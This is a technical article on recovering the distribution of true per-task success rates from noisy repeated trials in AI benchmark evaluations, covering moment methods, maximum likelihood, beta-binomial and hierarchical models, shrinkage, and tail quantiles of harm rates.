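Tian and colleagues estimate the kth moment without bias by taking every set of k trials on a task and finding the share of sets in which all k passed. With three passes in five trials, both trials passed in three of the ten pairs, which gives 0.3. Squaring the score of 0.6 would give 0.36. For the ten-task suite, the average over tasks is 0.33 with the unbiased method and 0.364 with squared scores, compared with a true value of 0.31.

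### Two trials per task

With two trials per task, the share of tasks passed twice estimates the mean of p². Subtracting the square of the mean of p gives the variance, so two trials identify the variance of p but not its quantiles. The two suites below show why.

| | Two-level suite | Three-level suite |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 50% of tasks at 0.3, 50% at 0.7 | 12.5% at 0.1, 75% at 0.5, 12.5% at 0.9 |
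| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Tasks passed in both of two trials | 29% | 29% |
| Tasks passed in all of three trials | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 90th percentile | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A third trial doesn't help here, because both distributions are symmetrical and so have the same third moment. A fourth trial does help, since the model passes exactly two of the four on 26.5% of tasks in the two-level suite and 29.3% in the three-level suite. But with 500 tasks, that share has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so an evaluator could easily miss the difference.

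A mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04 allow the 90th percentile to be anywhere from 0.475 to 1. The mean alone allows 0.444 to 1, so the second trial barely narrows the range. It limits the share of very reliable tasks more. If a share S of tasks has true rates at least d above the mean, the variance must be at least d²S/(1 − S). With a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, at most 20% of tasks can therefore have a true rate of 0.9 or more, compared with 56% if only the mean is known.

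Two trials per task can identify the whole distribution of true pass rates when its variance is zero. If a model passes half its trials overall and passes both trials on a quarter of the tasks, every task must have a true rate of 0.5. Tian and colleagues found nearly this pattern in the sexes of puppies in Norwegian litters of at least ten. The average chance of a male was 0.497 and the average squared chance was 0.249, close to the 0.247 that identical chances would give. They could not distinguish the distribution from one in which every litter had the same chance.

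### Testing whether tasks differ

*Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data* (Kania, Wasserman and Balakrishnan, 2025) shows that two trials per task are enough to test whether true rates differ at all. The test divides the variance after Cochran's correction by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average score. The evaluator then compares the result with the values that chance would produce if every task had the same true rate.

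Either suite in the table would easily pass such a test. With 500 tasks, two trials each and a true rate of 0.5 on every task, the corrected variance would average zero with a standard error of 0.011. A true variance of 0.04 is more than three times that standard error, so the data can clearly show that tasks differ even when they provide almost no information about the 90th percentile.

With m trials on each of n tasks, the smallest spread that a test can reliably detect is of order 1/(√m × n^(1/4)), as long as m is below roughly √n. Halving it takes four times as many trials per task or 16 times as many tasks. Testing whether the true rates follow one particular distribution is much harder, and in the worst case as hard as estimating the distribution. With m fixed, some differences cannot be detected however many tasks there are.

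The correction matters most when events are rare. Kania and colleagues reanalysed 42 medical studies of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, with 40 to 2,900 participants each. Cochran's original test gave p-values that round to zero, indicating that heart attack rates differed between studies, both among patients who took the drug and among those who did not. The debiased test gave p-values of 0.062 and 0.285, so neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

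### Error over the whole distribution

How much the missing moments matter depends on the error measure. Tian and colleagues and Vinayak and colleagues both use the area between two distribution functions, which equals the average gap between their quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1. The two-level and three-level suites are 0.2 apart by this measure, because their quantiles differ by 0.2 at every level. In other cases, the average gap can be small even though one tail quantile is far off.

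Any two distributions with the same first m moments are at most π/m apart. The distance here is the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any function of p whose slope never exceeds 1. A polynomial of degree m can approximate any such function to within π/(2m), and the polynomial has the same average under both distributions, so the averages of the original function differ by at most π/m. Tian and colleagues also show that some pairs with matching moments are at least 1/(2m) apart. With five trials, the largest possible distance between such distributions is therefore between 0.1 and 0.63.

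Their estimator calculates the m moments, then finds the mix of true rates on a fine grid whose moments match them most closely. Its error is at most π/m plus a term that grows roughly like 3^m and shrinks like 1/√n. High moments are hard to estimate precisely, so the guarantee is useful only when m is at most about log n (the natural logarithm, which is 6.2 for 500 tasks).

Vinayak and colleagues study maximum likelihood, which chooses a distribution that makes the observed scores as probable as possible.

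| Method | m up to about log n | Larger m |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1/√m | 1/√m |
| Moment matching | 1/m | no useful guarantee |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/m | 1/√(m log n) |

The table leaves out constants and, for the naive estimate, the error from having a limited number of tasks. No method can improve on the maximum likelihood rates by more than a constant factor. However, the proof for larger m covers values only up to just under n^(2/9), which for 500 tasks is only 4, less than log n. Vinayak and colleagues conjecture that the result holds up to nearly n^(2/3), which is 63 for 500 tasks.

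These guarantees cover the worst possible distribution, and real distributions can be easier to recover. Tian and colleagues tested their method on 25,156 scheduled flights with at least 50 records each, estimating how often each flight left at least 15 minutes late. They used 6 or 10 records per flight and recovered a distribution of these rates very close to the one from all the records.

Election data were less reassuring. Kania and colleagues used the winning party in about 3,100 US counties over eight presidential elections. Maximum likelihood put the counties into three clusters (reliably Democratic, reliably Republican and swing). Moment matching spread them out much more, even though the two estimates had nearly the same first eight moments. When Kania and colleagues fitted both estimates on half the counties and tested them on the rest, most tests rejected the moment-matching estimate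 but not the maximum likelihood one. It was possible to distinguish the estimates this way only because their moments did not match exactly.

### A smooth density at one point

Assuming that the density is smooth rules out many of the alternatives, but not all of them. Here are three smooth densities for the true rate p:

- 1, which spreads the rates evenly
- 12p − 30p² + 20p³
- 2 − 12p + 30p² − 20p³

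With two trials per task, all three predict that a third of tasks will have no passes, a third will have one, and a third will have two, but their 90th percentiles are 0.90, 0.94 and 0.85, respectively.

In *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters*, Lee and Kennedy (2026) use ripples like these to find the smallest error that any method can guarantee. They start with a flat density and add a ripple that averages to zero when multiplied by any polynomial of degree m or lower, so the predicted scores don't change. More trials rule out the wider ripples, and the narrower ones that remain must be shallow for the density to stay smooth.

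Their results concern the error in estimating the height of the density at one true rate away from 0 and 1. This differs from measuring error by the area between distribution functions, and they stress that neither set of results is a special case of the other. The number s describes how smooth the density is. Roughly, s = 1 means that the density has a limited slope, and s = 2 means that the slope changes at a limited rate.

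| Trials per task | Smallest guaranteed error, up to a constant | Effect of adding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to log n | m^(−s) | None |
| Between log n and n^(2/(2s+1)) | [m(1 + log(n/m^(s+1/2)))]^(−s/2) | Slight improvement |
| At least n^(2/(2s+1)) | n^(−s/(2s+1)) | Same as if the true rates were visible |

For 500 tasks and s = 2, the boundaries are at about 6 and 12 trials. With 5,000 tasks, they rise to about 9 and 30. For 500 tasks and a less smooth density (s = 1), the upper boundary is 63. The constants are unknown, so the real boundaries could be several times higher or lower, and these figures are not a recommendation to run 12 trials.

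The theory also requires the true rates to have a bounded density over the whole range from 0 to 1. This excludes suites where many tasks have true rates of exactly 0 or 1, as well as the U-shaped Beta curves that Zhou and colleagues fitted to programming problems.

### Unequal numbers of trials

Lee and Kennedy's method breaks the density into components of increasing fineness, where the kth component depends only on the first k moments. Trial noise weakens the finer components more. For a task with m trials, the weight of component k is

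λ(m, k) = m/(m + 2) × (m − 1)/(m + 3) × … × (m − k + 1)/(m + k + 1)

and it is zero if k is greater than m. Adding the weights of all tasks gives the effective number of tasks for that component. This is the number of visible true rates that would estimate the component equally well if the rates were spread evenly. The next table gives the effective number for 500 tasks.

| Trials per task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
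|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 each | 250 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 each | 357 | 179 | 60 | 12 | 1 |
| 20 each | 455 | 375 | 282 | 192 | 118 |
| 2 for 450 tasks, 32 for the other 50 | 272 | 87 | 35 | 27 | 20 |

Five trials per task technically identify the fifth moment, but 500 such tasks provide only about as much information on the fifth component as observing the true rate of one task directly. The last row uses the same total of 2,500 trials as running five on each of the 500 tasks. Spreading the trials evenly gives better estimates of the mean and variance, while concentrating them on a few tasks is better for finer detail. The evaluator must choose those tasks without looking at their results, because rerunning only the failures would bias the estimates.

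Simpler methods are more sensitive to tasks with few trials. *Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters with Trial Heterogeneity* (Lee, Baćak and Kennedy, 2026) gives an error bound for kernel density estimates, which estimate the density at a point from the number of measured scores near it. The bound depends on the harmonic mean of the trial counts, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/m over all tasks, where m is a task's number of trials. If half the tasks have 2 trials and half have 50, the ordinary mean is 26 but the harmonic mean is 3.8. If only 1% of tasks have 2 trials and the rest have 50, the harmonic mean is 40, so a few poorly measured tasks have little effect.

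Lee and colleagues also show that when the density is smooth enough (s of at least 2), replacing each score X/m, where X is the number of successes, with (X + 1)/(m + 2) removes the largest part of the bias bound. With 500 tasks and s = 2, by their analysis, trial noise stops mattering once the harmonic mean of trials per task reaches about 144 for ordinary scores or 42 for adjusted ones. Lee and Kennedy's method needs about 12. All three figures ignore constants.

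### Exact intervals for quantiles

An evaluator can also report the uncertainty in a quantile without assuming that the distribution is smooth or that m is large. Basu, Brill and Yekutieli (2023), in *Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples*, construct intervals that cover the true quantile at least as often as stated, whatever the distribution of true rates. They assume only that the tasks are independent draws and that the trials on each task are independent with a constant success rate. To find a 95% upper limit for the quantile at level τ:

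1. List candidate values from high to low.
2. For each candidate c, suppose that the quantile is at least c.
3. Find the distribution that fits this supposition and produces the most low scores. It has a share τ of tasks at a true rate of 0 and the rest at exactly c.
4. Count the tasks that score c or lower. If even this distribution would produce so high a count less than 5% of the time, reject c and try the next candidate.
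5. Stop at the first candidate that survives. The upper limit is the last one rejected.

In their example, 80 tasks have 20 trials each and the true rates follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, whose 40th percentile is 0.433. The upper limit would be 0.47 if the true rates were visible, but it is 0.72 when computed from the measured scores. The limit is this high because a task with a true rate of c has about a 50% chance of scoring c or lower. Step 4 must therefore allow for about 70% of tasks at or below c, instead of 40%.

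Counting scores up to a cut-off below the candidate value reduces this problem. To test a candidate of 0.668, for instance, Basu and colleagues count the tasks that score 0.55 or lower. Under the distribution in step 3, this count would average about 41 of the 80 tasks (51%) and rarely exceed 48. The actual count is 50, so they reject the candidate, and the upper limit falls to 0.668. Using a Bayesian estimate of the distribution instead of raw counts, with a smaller gap between cut-off and candidate, lowers the limit to 0.632. The best gap depends on the data, so they suggest choosing it on 10–20% of the tasks and computing the interval from the rest.

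Adding tasks narrows the interval only up to a point. The next table gives the lowest upper limit this method can reach with unlimited tasks, for two distributions whose 40th percentile is 0.433.

| Trials per task | True rates follow Beta(2, 2) | 41% of tasks at 0.433, the rest at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.674 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.607 | 0.880 |
| 1,000 | 0.473 | 0.506 |

With the Beta distribution, the limit is slightly higher with 1,000 trials on each of an unlimited number of tasks than with 80 tasks whose true rates are known. The limits are worse in the last column because the true rates jump from 0.433 to 1 just above the 40th percentile, and noise blurs the jump.

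Basu and colleagues leave open whether another method could produce shorter intervals without assuming a shape. One can with two trials and the Beta distribution, which has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. If the 40th percentile were c, at least 60% of tasks would have true rates of c or more, and the variance would be at least 1.5(c − 0.5)². So c cannot exceed 0.683, which is below their method's upper limit of 0.707. The upper limit of an interval based on estimates of the mean and variance would approach 0.683 as the number of tasks grew.

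The method also handles unequal trial counts. Basu and colleagues applied it to 844 surgical patients, using how many lymph nodes surgeons removed from each patient and how many of those were malignant. The 90% interval for the share of patients with a true malignancy rate of zero runs from 0 to 42%. Its lower end is 0 because a limited number of trials cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a very low one. The same is true for benchmark problems that a model has never solved.

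## Methods that keep the number of trials fixed

The analytic correction and the jackknife assume that the noise is small. An evaluator can instead use the exact distribution of the noise, which is binomial for pass-or-fail trials. These methods don't need more trials as the suite grows. They still can't recover more moments than the trials identify, so many distributions fit the scores equally well, and each method needs a rule for selecting one.

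Most of the examples below use a very large suite with five trials per task. The true rates in this suite are spread from 0.1 to 0.9, like those in the ten-task suite.

### Maximum likelihood

In the 1960s F. M. Lord, who worked on psychological testing, wanted to estimate, from short tests alone, the distribution of people's chances of answering a question correctly. Maximum likelihood is one way to do this.

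Let h_j be the share of tasks with j successes in m trials. Under a proposed distribution of true rates, the expected share is

E_j = average over tasks of C(m, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(m − j)

The log-likelihood per task is the sum of h_j × log E_j over all j from 0 to m. Vinayak and colleagues point out that maximizing it brings the expected shares as close as possible to the observed ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. A simple algorithm is:

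1. List candidate true rates, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and give them equal weights.
2. Compute every E_j from the current weights.
3. For each candidate p, compute D(p), the sum over j of h_j × C(m, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(m − j) / E_j.
4. Multiply each candidate's weight by its D(p), and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

D(p) is above 1 when giving more weight to p would improve the fit. Every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, so the procedure moves toward the best fit from any starting point that gives every candidate some weight.

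The estimated distribution often puts all its weight on a few rates, which appear as spikes. At the maximum, D(p) can't exceed 1 anywhere, and it must equal 1 at every rate that keeps some weight. But D(p) is a polynomial in p of degree m, and a polynomial of degree 5 that never exceeds 1 between 0 and 1 can equal 1 at no more than three points in that range, counting the ends. There are therefore at most three spikes with five trials and at most 11 with 20 trials. Spikes don't show that the tasks fall into distinct groups, because they would appear even if the true rates were spread smoothly.

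The exception is a perfect fit, where every E_j equals h_j and D(p) is 1 everywhere. More than one distribution then fits the scores equally well. Vinayak and colleagues note that very often no distribution matches the observed shares perfectly, and the ten scores in the original table are an example. On a very large suite, a perfect fit is normally possible, so these ties appear.

In the five-trial example, two quite different sets of spikes predict exactly the same scores as the true rates. One has 25% of tasks at 0.16, 49% at 0.50 and 25% at 0.84. The other has 4.4% at each of 0 and 1, and 45.6% at each of 0.30 and 0.70.

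| Distribution | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Tasks still unsolved after 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.3% |
| Three spikes | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.8% |
| Four spikes | 0.70 | 1.00 | 4.4% |
| Naive estimate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.6% |

Either answer is much better than the naive estimate of how many tasks would stay unsolved, but an evaluator who saw only one of them could be badly misled about the 99th percentile. Reporting the whole range is safer. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) use special few-spike distributions, such as the two in the table, to compute the exact range of pass@k values that fit the data when k exceeds the number of trials. Every distribution that fits the five-trial scores leaves between 0.8% and 4.4% of tasks unsolved after 20 attempts.

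Maximum likelihood still has practical advantages. It needs no bandwidth, handles unequal numbers of trials, and works when true rates cluster at 0 and 1, a case where the analytic correction fails. Vinayak and colleagues think a more elaborate form of moment matching could reach the same accuracy in theory, but consider it unwieldy because it needs a lot of tuning.

Assuming a shape for the density can rule out the spikes. Ye and Bickel assume that it is U-shaped and estimate where its falling and rising parts begin and end. They were studying a genetics method that repeatedly clusters genes and records how often each one joins a known group. Their guarantee requires the number of trials to grow at least as fast as n^(2/3), which is 63 trials per task for 500 tasks if one ignores constants. They could run their clustering as often as they liked, but few evaluators can afford that many runs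 of an agent.

### Deconvolution

When scores are continuous, a measured score is the sum of a true value and an error. Deconvolution estimates the distribution of the true values from the distribution of the measured scores. The simplest version requires errors that have a known distribution and don't depend on the true value. A judge's marks or averages over many items may meet these conditions, but pass-or-fail scores don't, because their noise depends on the true pass rate.

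The usual method, deconvolution, describes a distribution as a combination of waves, with high-frequency waves for the fine detail. Normal noise with variance v shrinks a wave of frequency t by a factor of exp(−vt²/2), so deconvolution divides each observed wave by that factor. With a noise variance of 1, it multiplies the wave at frequency 3 by 90. On a suite of 500 tasks, this raises the sampling error in that wave from about 0.045 to about 4, although the true wave can be no larger than 1.

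The software therefore has to discard waves above some cut-off frequency. The highest usable frequency grows only like the square root of log n, from about 2.5 with 500 tasks to 3.3 with 50,000, so a hundred times as many tasks improve the resolution by only about a third. With enough tasks, deconvolution would remove all the bias even if noise made up half the variance, which the small-noise corrections would not do, but the suite might have to be impractically large.

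Jochmans and Weidner object that deconvolution converges very slowly and can behave badly in small samples. They also object that it is unclear how to get confidence intervals from it. They argue that an estimate with a small remaining bias and a usable confidence interval is better than one that is right only in the limit.

Bradley Efron proposed a compromise in 2016. It assumes that the logarithm of the density is a smooth curve with only a few adjustable parameters:

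1. Choose a grid of possible true values and a handful of smooth basis curves.
2. Set the log-density to a weighted sum of those curves.
3. Work out the distribution of scores that this density would produce once noise is added.
4. Choose the weights that maximize the likelihood, minus a small penalty for extreme weights.

This also works with binomial noise, and it replaces the spikes of maximum likelihood with a smooth curve. Because there are so few parameters, the random error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n and ordinary standard errors are available, but they assume that the chosen family of curves is correct. A suite with a quarter of its tasks at exactly 0 would need a separate spike at 0, because a smooth curve would spread those tasks over nearby rates.

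Later work partly answers the objection about intervals. Ignatiadis and Wager (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis*, put a confidence band around the distribution of the scores. They then search all distributions of true values consistent with the band for the lowest and highest values of the quantity they want. They mainly study quantities such as the average true value among tasks with a given score, but one could run the same search for a percentile. In the five-trial example, the interval for the 90th percentile would have to cover at least 0.70 to 0.84, even with unlimited tasks. Such an interval is valid but may be too wide to settle a decision.

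### Fitting a beta distribution

The beta distribution goes further than Efron's family and leaves only two parameters, a and b. An evaluator can fit it by matching the mean μ and the variance V of the true rates:

a + b = μ(1 − μ)/V − 1, with a = μ(a + b)

In the five-trial example, μ is 0.5 and Cochran's correction gives V = 0.06, so a + b is 3.17, and a and b are both 1.58. The resulting curve has a 90th percentile of 0.84, compared with a true value of 0.80 and a naive estimate of 1.00. Its 99th percentile is 0.96, compared with a true value of 0.90. Under this curve, 2.0% of tasks would remain unsolved after 20 attempts.

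The true rates take only nine values and don't follow a beta distribution, yet the fitted curve predicts the share of tasks with each number of successes to within 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator would need well over 50,000 tasks to detect the difference. A good fit to the scores is therefore weak evidence that the curve is accurate in the tail.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use a beta distribution to predict success over many attempts. They had 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100–200 problems, covering competitive programming, maths and attempts to get harmful answers. They fitted several methods to a small part of the data and compared the predictions with the rest. Their version maximizes the beta-binomial likelihood, in which a task with s successes in m trials contributes

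C(m, s) × Be(a + s, b + m − s) / Be(a, b)

where Be is the beta function. This formula averages the binomial probability over every true rate the task might have, so it allows for trial noise automatically.

Its predictions were the closest to the truth across models and datasets. A common alternative fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k, and often predicted success rates above 100%. Another alternative, adapted from a method in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, sorts measured scores into bins and fits a beta distribution to the counts, as though the scores were true rates. It consistently underestimated success over many attempts.

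In a simulation, Kazdan and colleagues drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 for 64 problems, allowed 256 attempts in total, and predicted pass@1,000. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Method | Same number of attempts per problem | More attempts on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial likelihood | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Beta fitted to binned scores | 17 | 5 |

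With four attempts per problem, about a fifth of the problems would score zero, and the binned method treats them as nearly impossible. The test favors the beta-binomial method because an even spread is a beta distribution with a = b = 1.

The last column uses a rule that gives the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or to the one with the fewest attempts if several are tied. Choosing problems by their results would bias the moment estimates, but it doesn't bias the beta-binomial fit if the evaluator includes every attempt. The rule depends only on results already in the data, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve a or b, and the best-fitting values stay the same.

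Extra attempts on hard problems help because success over many attempts depends almost entirely on the problems with true success rates near 0. In another simulation, half the problems had a true rate of 0.3 and the other half were impossible. When every problem got the same number of attempts, the method predicted too much success because it couldn't distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the better fit.

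They also warn that, with more data, the estimate converges only to the best-fitting beta distribution, which may not match the benchmark's actual distribution. Singh and Singh similarly want evaluators to report direct estimates of pass@k separately from predictions that depend on an assumed model. The beta forecasts' success on these datasets is encouraging, but it is evidence only about the models and problems tested.

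### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

A hierarchical model extends the same idea to several models, task types and settings at once. It treats the tasks as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all of them together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for this kind of modelling.

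Their most relevant example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. They ran four models with up to ten repeats per task, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11,650 results. Most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1. The model has two layers:

- The number of successes on a task is binomial, with true rate θ.
- θ follows a Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ) distribution, where p depends on the AI model, the task, its difficulty level and the reasoning effort.

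Here φ corresponds to a + b, and a small φ pushes true rates towards 0 and 1. Luettgau and colleagues compared this beta-binomial version with a purely binomial one, in which θ always equals p. The beta-binomial version did better on a standard estimate of how well a model predicts new data, and they recommend it for agent evaluations. Using it, they found that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

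The statistical model uses a single φ for all four AI models. This is a strong assumption when studying reliability, because a + b varied widely between AI models in Zhou and colleagues' fits. If two AI models differ that much in consistency, a shared φ will understate the consistency of one and overstate that of the other. Giving each AI model its own φ would change the formula only slightly, but each estimate would rest on less data.

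Other recent uses also focus on averages, effects and rankings. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. As the amount of data changed, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort moved a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that resamples groups of results. Stable estimates are useful when each run is expensive, but the stability can also come from the model's assumptions. NIST finds that well-specified models of a related kind give similar accuracy figures to simpler methods and estimate the uncertainty more efficiently, but require more assumptions. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) applies a Bayesian model to each question's results and ranks AI models on maths competitions. Its rankings stabilised with fewer samples than rankings by pass@k.

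None of these results tests whether hierarchical models recover the tails of the distribution of true rates. The models could be used to estimate those tails, but the evaluator has to choose the right output.

### Why shrinkage gives the wrong spread

Software for fitting hierarchical models usually reports a best estimate for each task, which is the task's score moved towards the average. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this shrinkage because it makes individual estimates more stable. Noise is more likely to have raised a very high score than lowered it, so moving the score down reduces the expected error.

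If the true values have variance ψ² and the noise has variance v, the standard shrinkage formula multiplies each score's distance from the mean by ψ²/(ψ² + v). If both variances are 1, the measured scores have a variance of 2, and shrinkage halves their distances from the mean, which reduces the variance to 0.5. For normal distributions, the 90th percentile is then 1.28 above the mean for the true values, 1.81 for the measured scores and 0.91 for the shrunken scores. Using shrinkage to correct the spread would therefore replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

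The missing variance is the uncertainty about each task's true value. A shrunken score is the average of the true values the task might have, so it does not show how much those values differ. In this example, half the true variance comes from differences between the shrunken scores and half from the remaining uncertainty around them.

The beta fit has the same problem. Its best estimate for a task with s successes in five trials is (1.58 + s)/8.17, which ranges from 0.19 for no successes to 0.81 for five. A fifth of the tasks have true rates outside that range, at 0.1 or 0.9.

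Jochmans and Weidner tested shrinkage in the same simulations as their own corrections. They used a flexible version that adds to each score the noise variance times the slope of the log-density of the scores. This slope is negative in the upper tail of a bell-shaped distribution, so high scores move down.

| Tasks, trials | Mean squared error of individual scores | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
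| 50, 3 | 1.667 | 1.233 |
| 100, 4 | 1.246 | 1.018 |
| 200, 5 | 1.000 | 0.874 |

(They label these figures root mean squared errors, but the middle column matches the noise variances of 5/3, 5/4 and 1, so they must be mean squared errors.)

Shrinkage made the individual estimates 13–26% more accurate by this measure. The distribution of the shrunken scores was also less biased than the naive one, but its bias was still of order 1/m. As the numbers of tasks and trials grew, the shrunken distribution moved towards the naive distribution instead of the true one, while the confidence bands of the corrected estimates settled around the true distribution.

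A simple fix is to shrink the scores less, multiplying each score's distance from the mean by the square root of ψ²/(ψ² + v). When ψ² and v are both 1, the factor is 0.71 and the rescaled scores have a variance of 1, the same as the true values. If the true values and the noise are both normal, every percentile is also correct.

For pass-or-fail scores, rescaling corrects the variance but not the shape of the distribution. In the five-trial example, the scaling factor is 0.78, so scores of 0 and 1 become 0.11 and 0.89, with four other values in between. The 90th and 99th percentiles are both 0.89, but the true values are 0.80 and 0.90.

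With a beta or hierarchical model, it is better to read percentiles from the fitted distribution itself. If the evaluator wants percentiles for the particular tasks tested, the software can randomly draw a plausible true rate for each task, compute the percentile of those draws, and repeat this many times. In the normal example, each set of draws has a variance of 0.5 from the shrunken scores plus 0.5 from the remaining uncertainty, which restores the true variance of 1. The repeated draws also give an interval for the percentile, but that interval is only as reliable as the assumed shape of the distribution.

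## Tail quantiles of harm rates

A fitted distribution is hardest to check in its tail, where few scores lie. Trial noise also distorts the tail the most.

Suppose that for every prompt, a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer, and an evaluator runs each prompt ten times. About 90% of the prompts produce no harmful answers and score 0, 9% produce one and score 10%, and 0.4% produce more. Every percentile of the true rates is 1%, but the measured median is 0 and the measured 95th percentile is 10%, which is ten times too high.

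| Trials per prompt | Prompts scoring 0 | Measured median | Measured 95th percentile | Measured 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The corrections for small noise don't help with ten trials per prompt. The jackknife splits the trials into two halves of five. With five trials, 95.1% of prompts score 0, so the 95th percentile in each half is 0. The jackknife estimate is therefore 2 × 10% − 0 = 20%, double the naive estimate. The analytic correction leaves the naive estimate at 10%.

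### Why the tail is harder than the middle

In a suite of 500 prompts, only five lie above the 99th percentile. The density is also low there, so a small error in the distribution function F causes a larger error in the percentile. For a standard normal distribution, an error of 0.001 in F moves the median by 0.0025 and the 99th percentile by about 0.04.

The highest scores are also partly due to luck. If 500 prompts all have a 1% harm rate and each is tried ten times, at least one prompt will score 20% or more in nearly nine out of ten such suites. Because the prompts all have the same harm rate, a list of the most dangerous ones would reflect only chance.

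Noise still distorts the tail when prompts have different true harm rates. The next table assumes unlimited prompts with harm rates drawn from the earlier Beta(1, 99) distribution, which averages 1%.

| Trials per prompt | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 3.0% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 4.7% | 7.0% |

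With 20 trials, the measured 95th percentile is 5% here, but it would also be 5% if every prompt had a harm rate of exactly 1%. An evaluator cannot distinguish these two kinds of suite from the measured 95th percentile alone.

Rerunning only the highest-scoring prompts is a check that requires relatively few extra answers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts have a harm rate of 30% and the rest have a rate of 0.1%. After ten trials each, about 20 prompts will have produced a harmful answer, roughly half of them from the low-rate group. Running 100 more trials on each of those 20 prompts will separate the two groups, using 2,000 extra answers instead of 100,000 for the whole suite. The evaluator should score the rerun prompts on the new trials only, because the prompts were selected for their high scores on the old ones. This method works because the dangerous prompts have a high enough harm rate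 to show up in the first ten trials. If their rate were 1%, those trials would catch only about one of the ten.

### When the highest scores share the tail of the true rates

Morozov (2023), in *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity*, works out when noisy estimates can reveal extreme quantiles. The set-up is close to that of Jochmans and Weidner, but the noise can depend on the true value in any way. The results build on extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random draws. For almost all textbook continuous distributions, the largest draw follows one of three patterns once rescaled. A number called the extreme value index, γ, says which:

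- γ is positive for distributions with a long power-law tail, such as wealth.
- γ is zero for lighter tails, such as the normal distribution's.
- γ is negative for most distributions that stop at a finite maximum.

Morozov's main condition, tail equivalence, requires that noise move the far quantiles by much less than the typical gaps between the highest true values. If it holds, the highest measured score follows the same pattern as the highest true value. Otherwise, for at least one possible relationship between noise and true values, the highest measured score would follow a different pattern or never settle into one.

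Whether the condition holds depends on γ. With normal noise, the number of trials must grow a little faster than n^(−2γ). When γ is positive, this hardly restricts the number of trials, because the highest true values move further apart as the suite grows. When γ is negative, the highest true values get closer together near the maximum, so the noise must shrink enough to keep them distinguishable.

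A harm rate can't exceed 1, so γ can't be positive and the easiest case never applies. Most of the other conditions are realistic for pass-or-fail scores. Tasks must be independent draws, but the noise can be discrete and its shape can change with the true rate, neither of which Jochmans and Weidner's corrections allow. The required number of trials is much harder to meet. If rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, γ is −1, and ten times as many prompts would need more than 100 times as many trials each. The factor is this large because the condition has to cover every kind of noise. Pass-or-fail noise shrinks near a rate of 1, which lowers the factor to about ten, but few evaluators could run even that many trials.

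For rates that follow the Beta(1, 99) distribution, γ is only about −0.01, so the required number of trials hardly grows with the size of the suite, but it is high even for small suites. Among 500 such prompts, the highest true rate is typically around 6%, and the gaps between the top few are around 1 percentage point or less. At 6%, the standard deviation of the noise is 5.3 points with 20 trials, 0.8 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000. The order of the highest scores is therefore mostly noise with 20 trials, and it takes thousands of trials for the true rates to determine it.

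When tail equivalence does hold, Morozov builds confidence intervals from ratios of the highest scores. To find a 95% interval for the 95th percentile of 200 tasks:

1. Take the score at the measured 95th percentile, which has ten scores above it, as the reference.
2. Find the gap between the highest score and, say, the third highest.
3. Consider the ratio (true percentile − reference) / gap. The unknown scale of the tail cancels out, so for large samples the ratio's distribution depends only on γ.
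4. Estimate that distribution by computing a matching ratio in many smaller subsamples of the tasks. In subsamples of 50, for example, ten tasks lie above the 80th percentile, so the 80th percentile of the full data stands in for the true one.
5. Multiply the gap by the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios, and add each result to the reference.

This needs no estimate of γ or of the noise variance, but the top scores must differ. With ten trials per prompt and harm rates near 1%, the highest scores will often tie, which makes the gap zero and the ratio undefined. Ties are a sign that there are too few trials.

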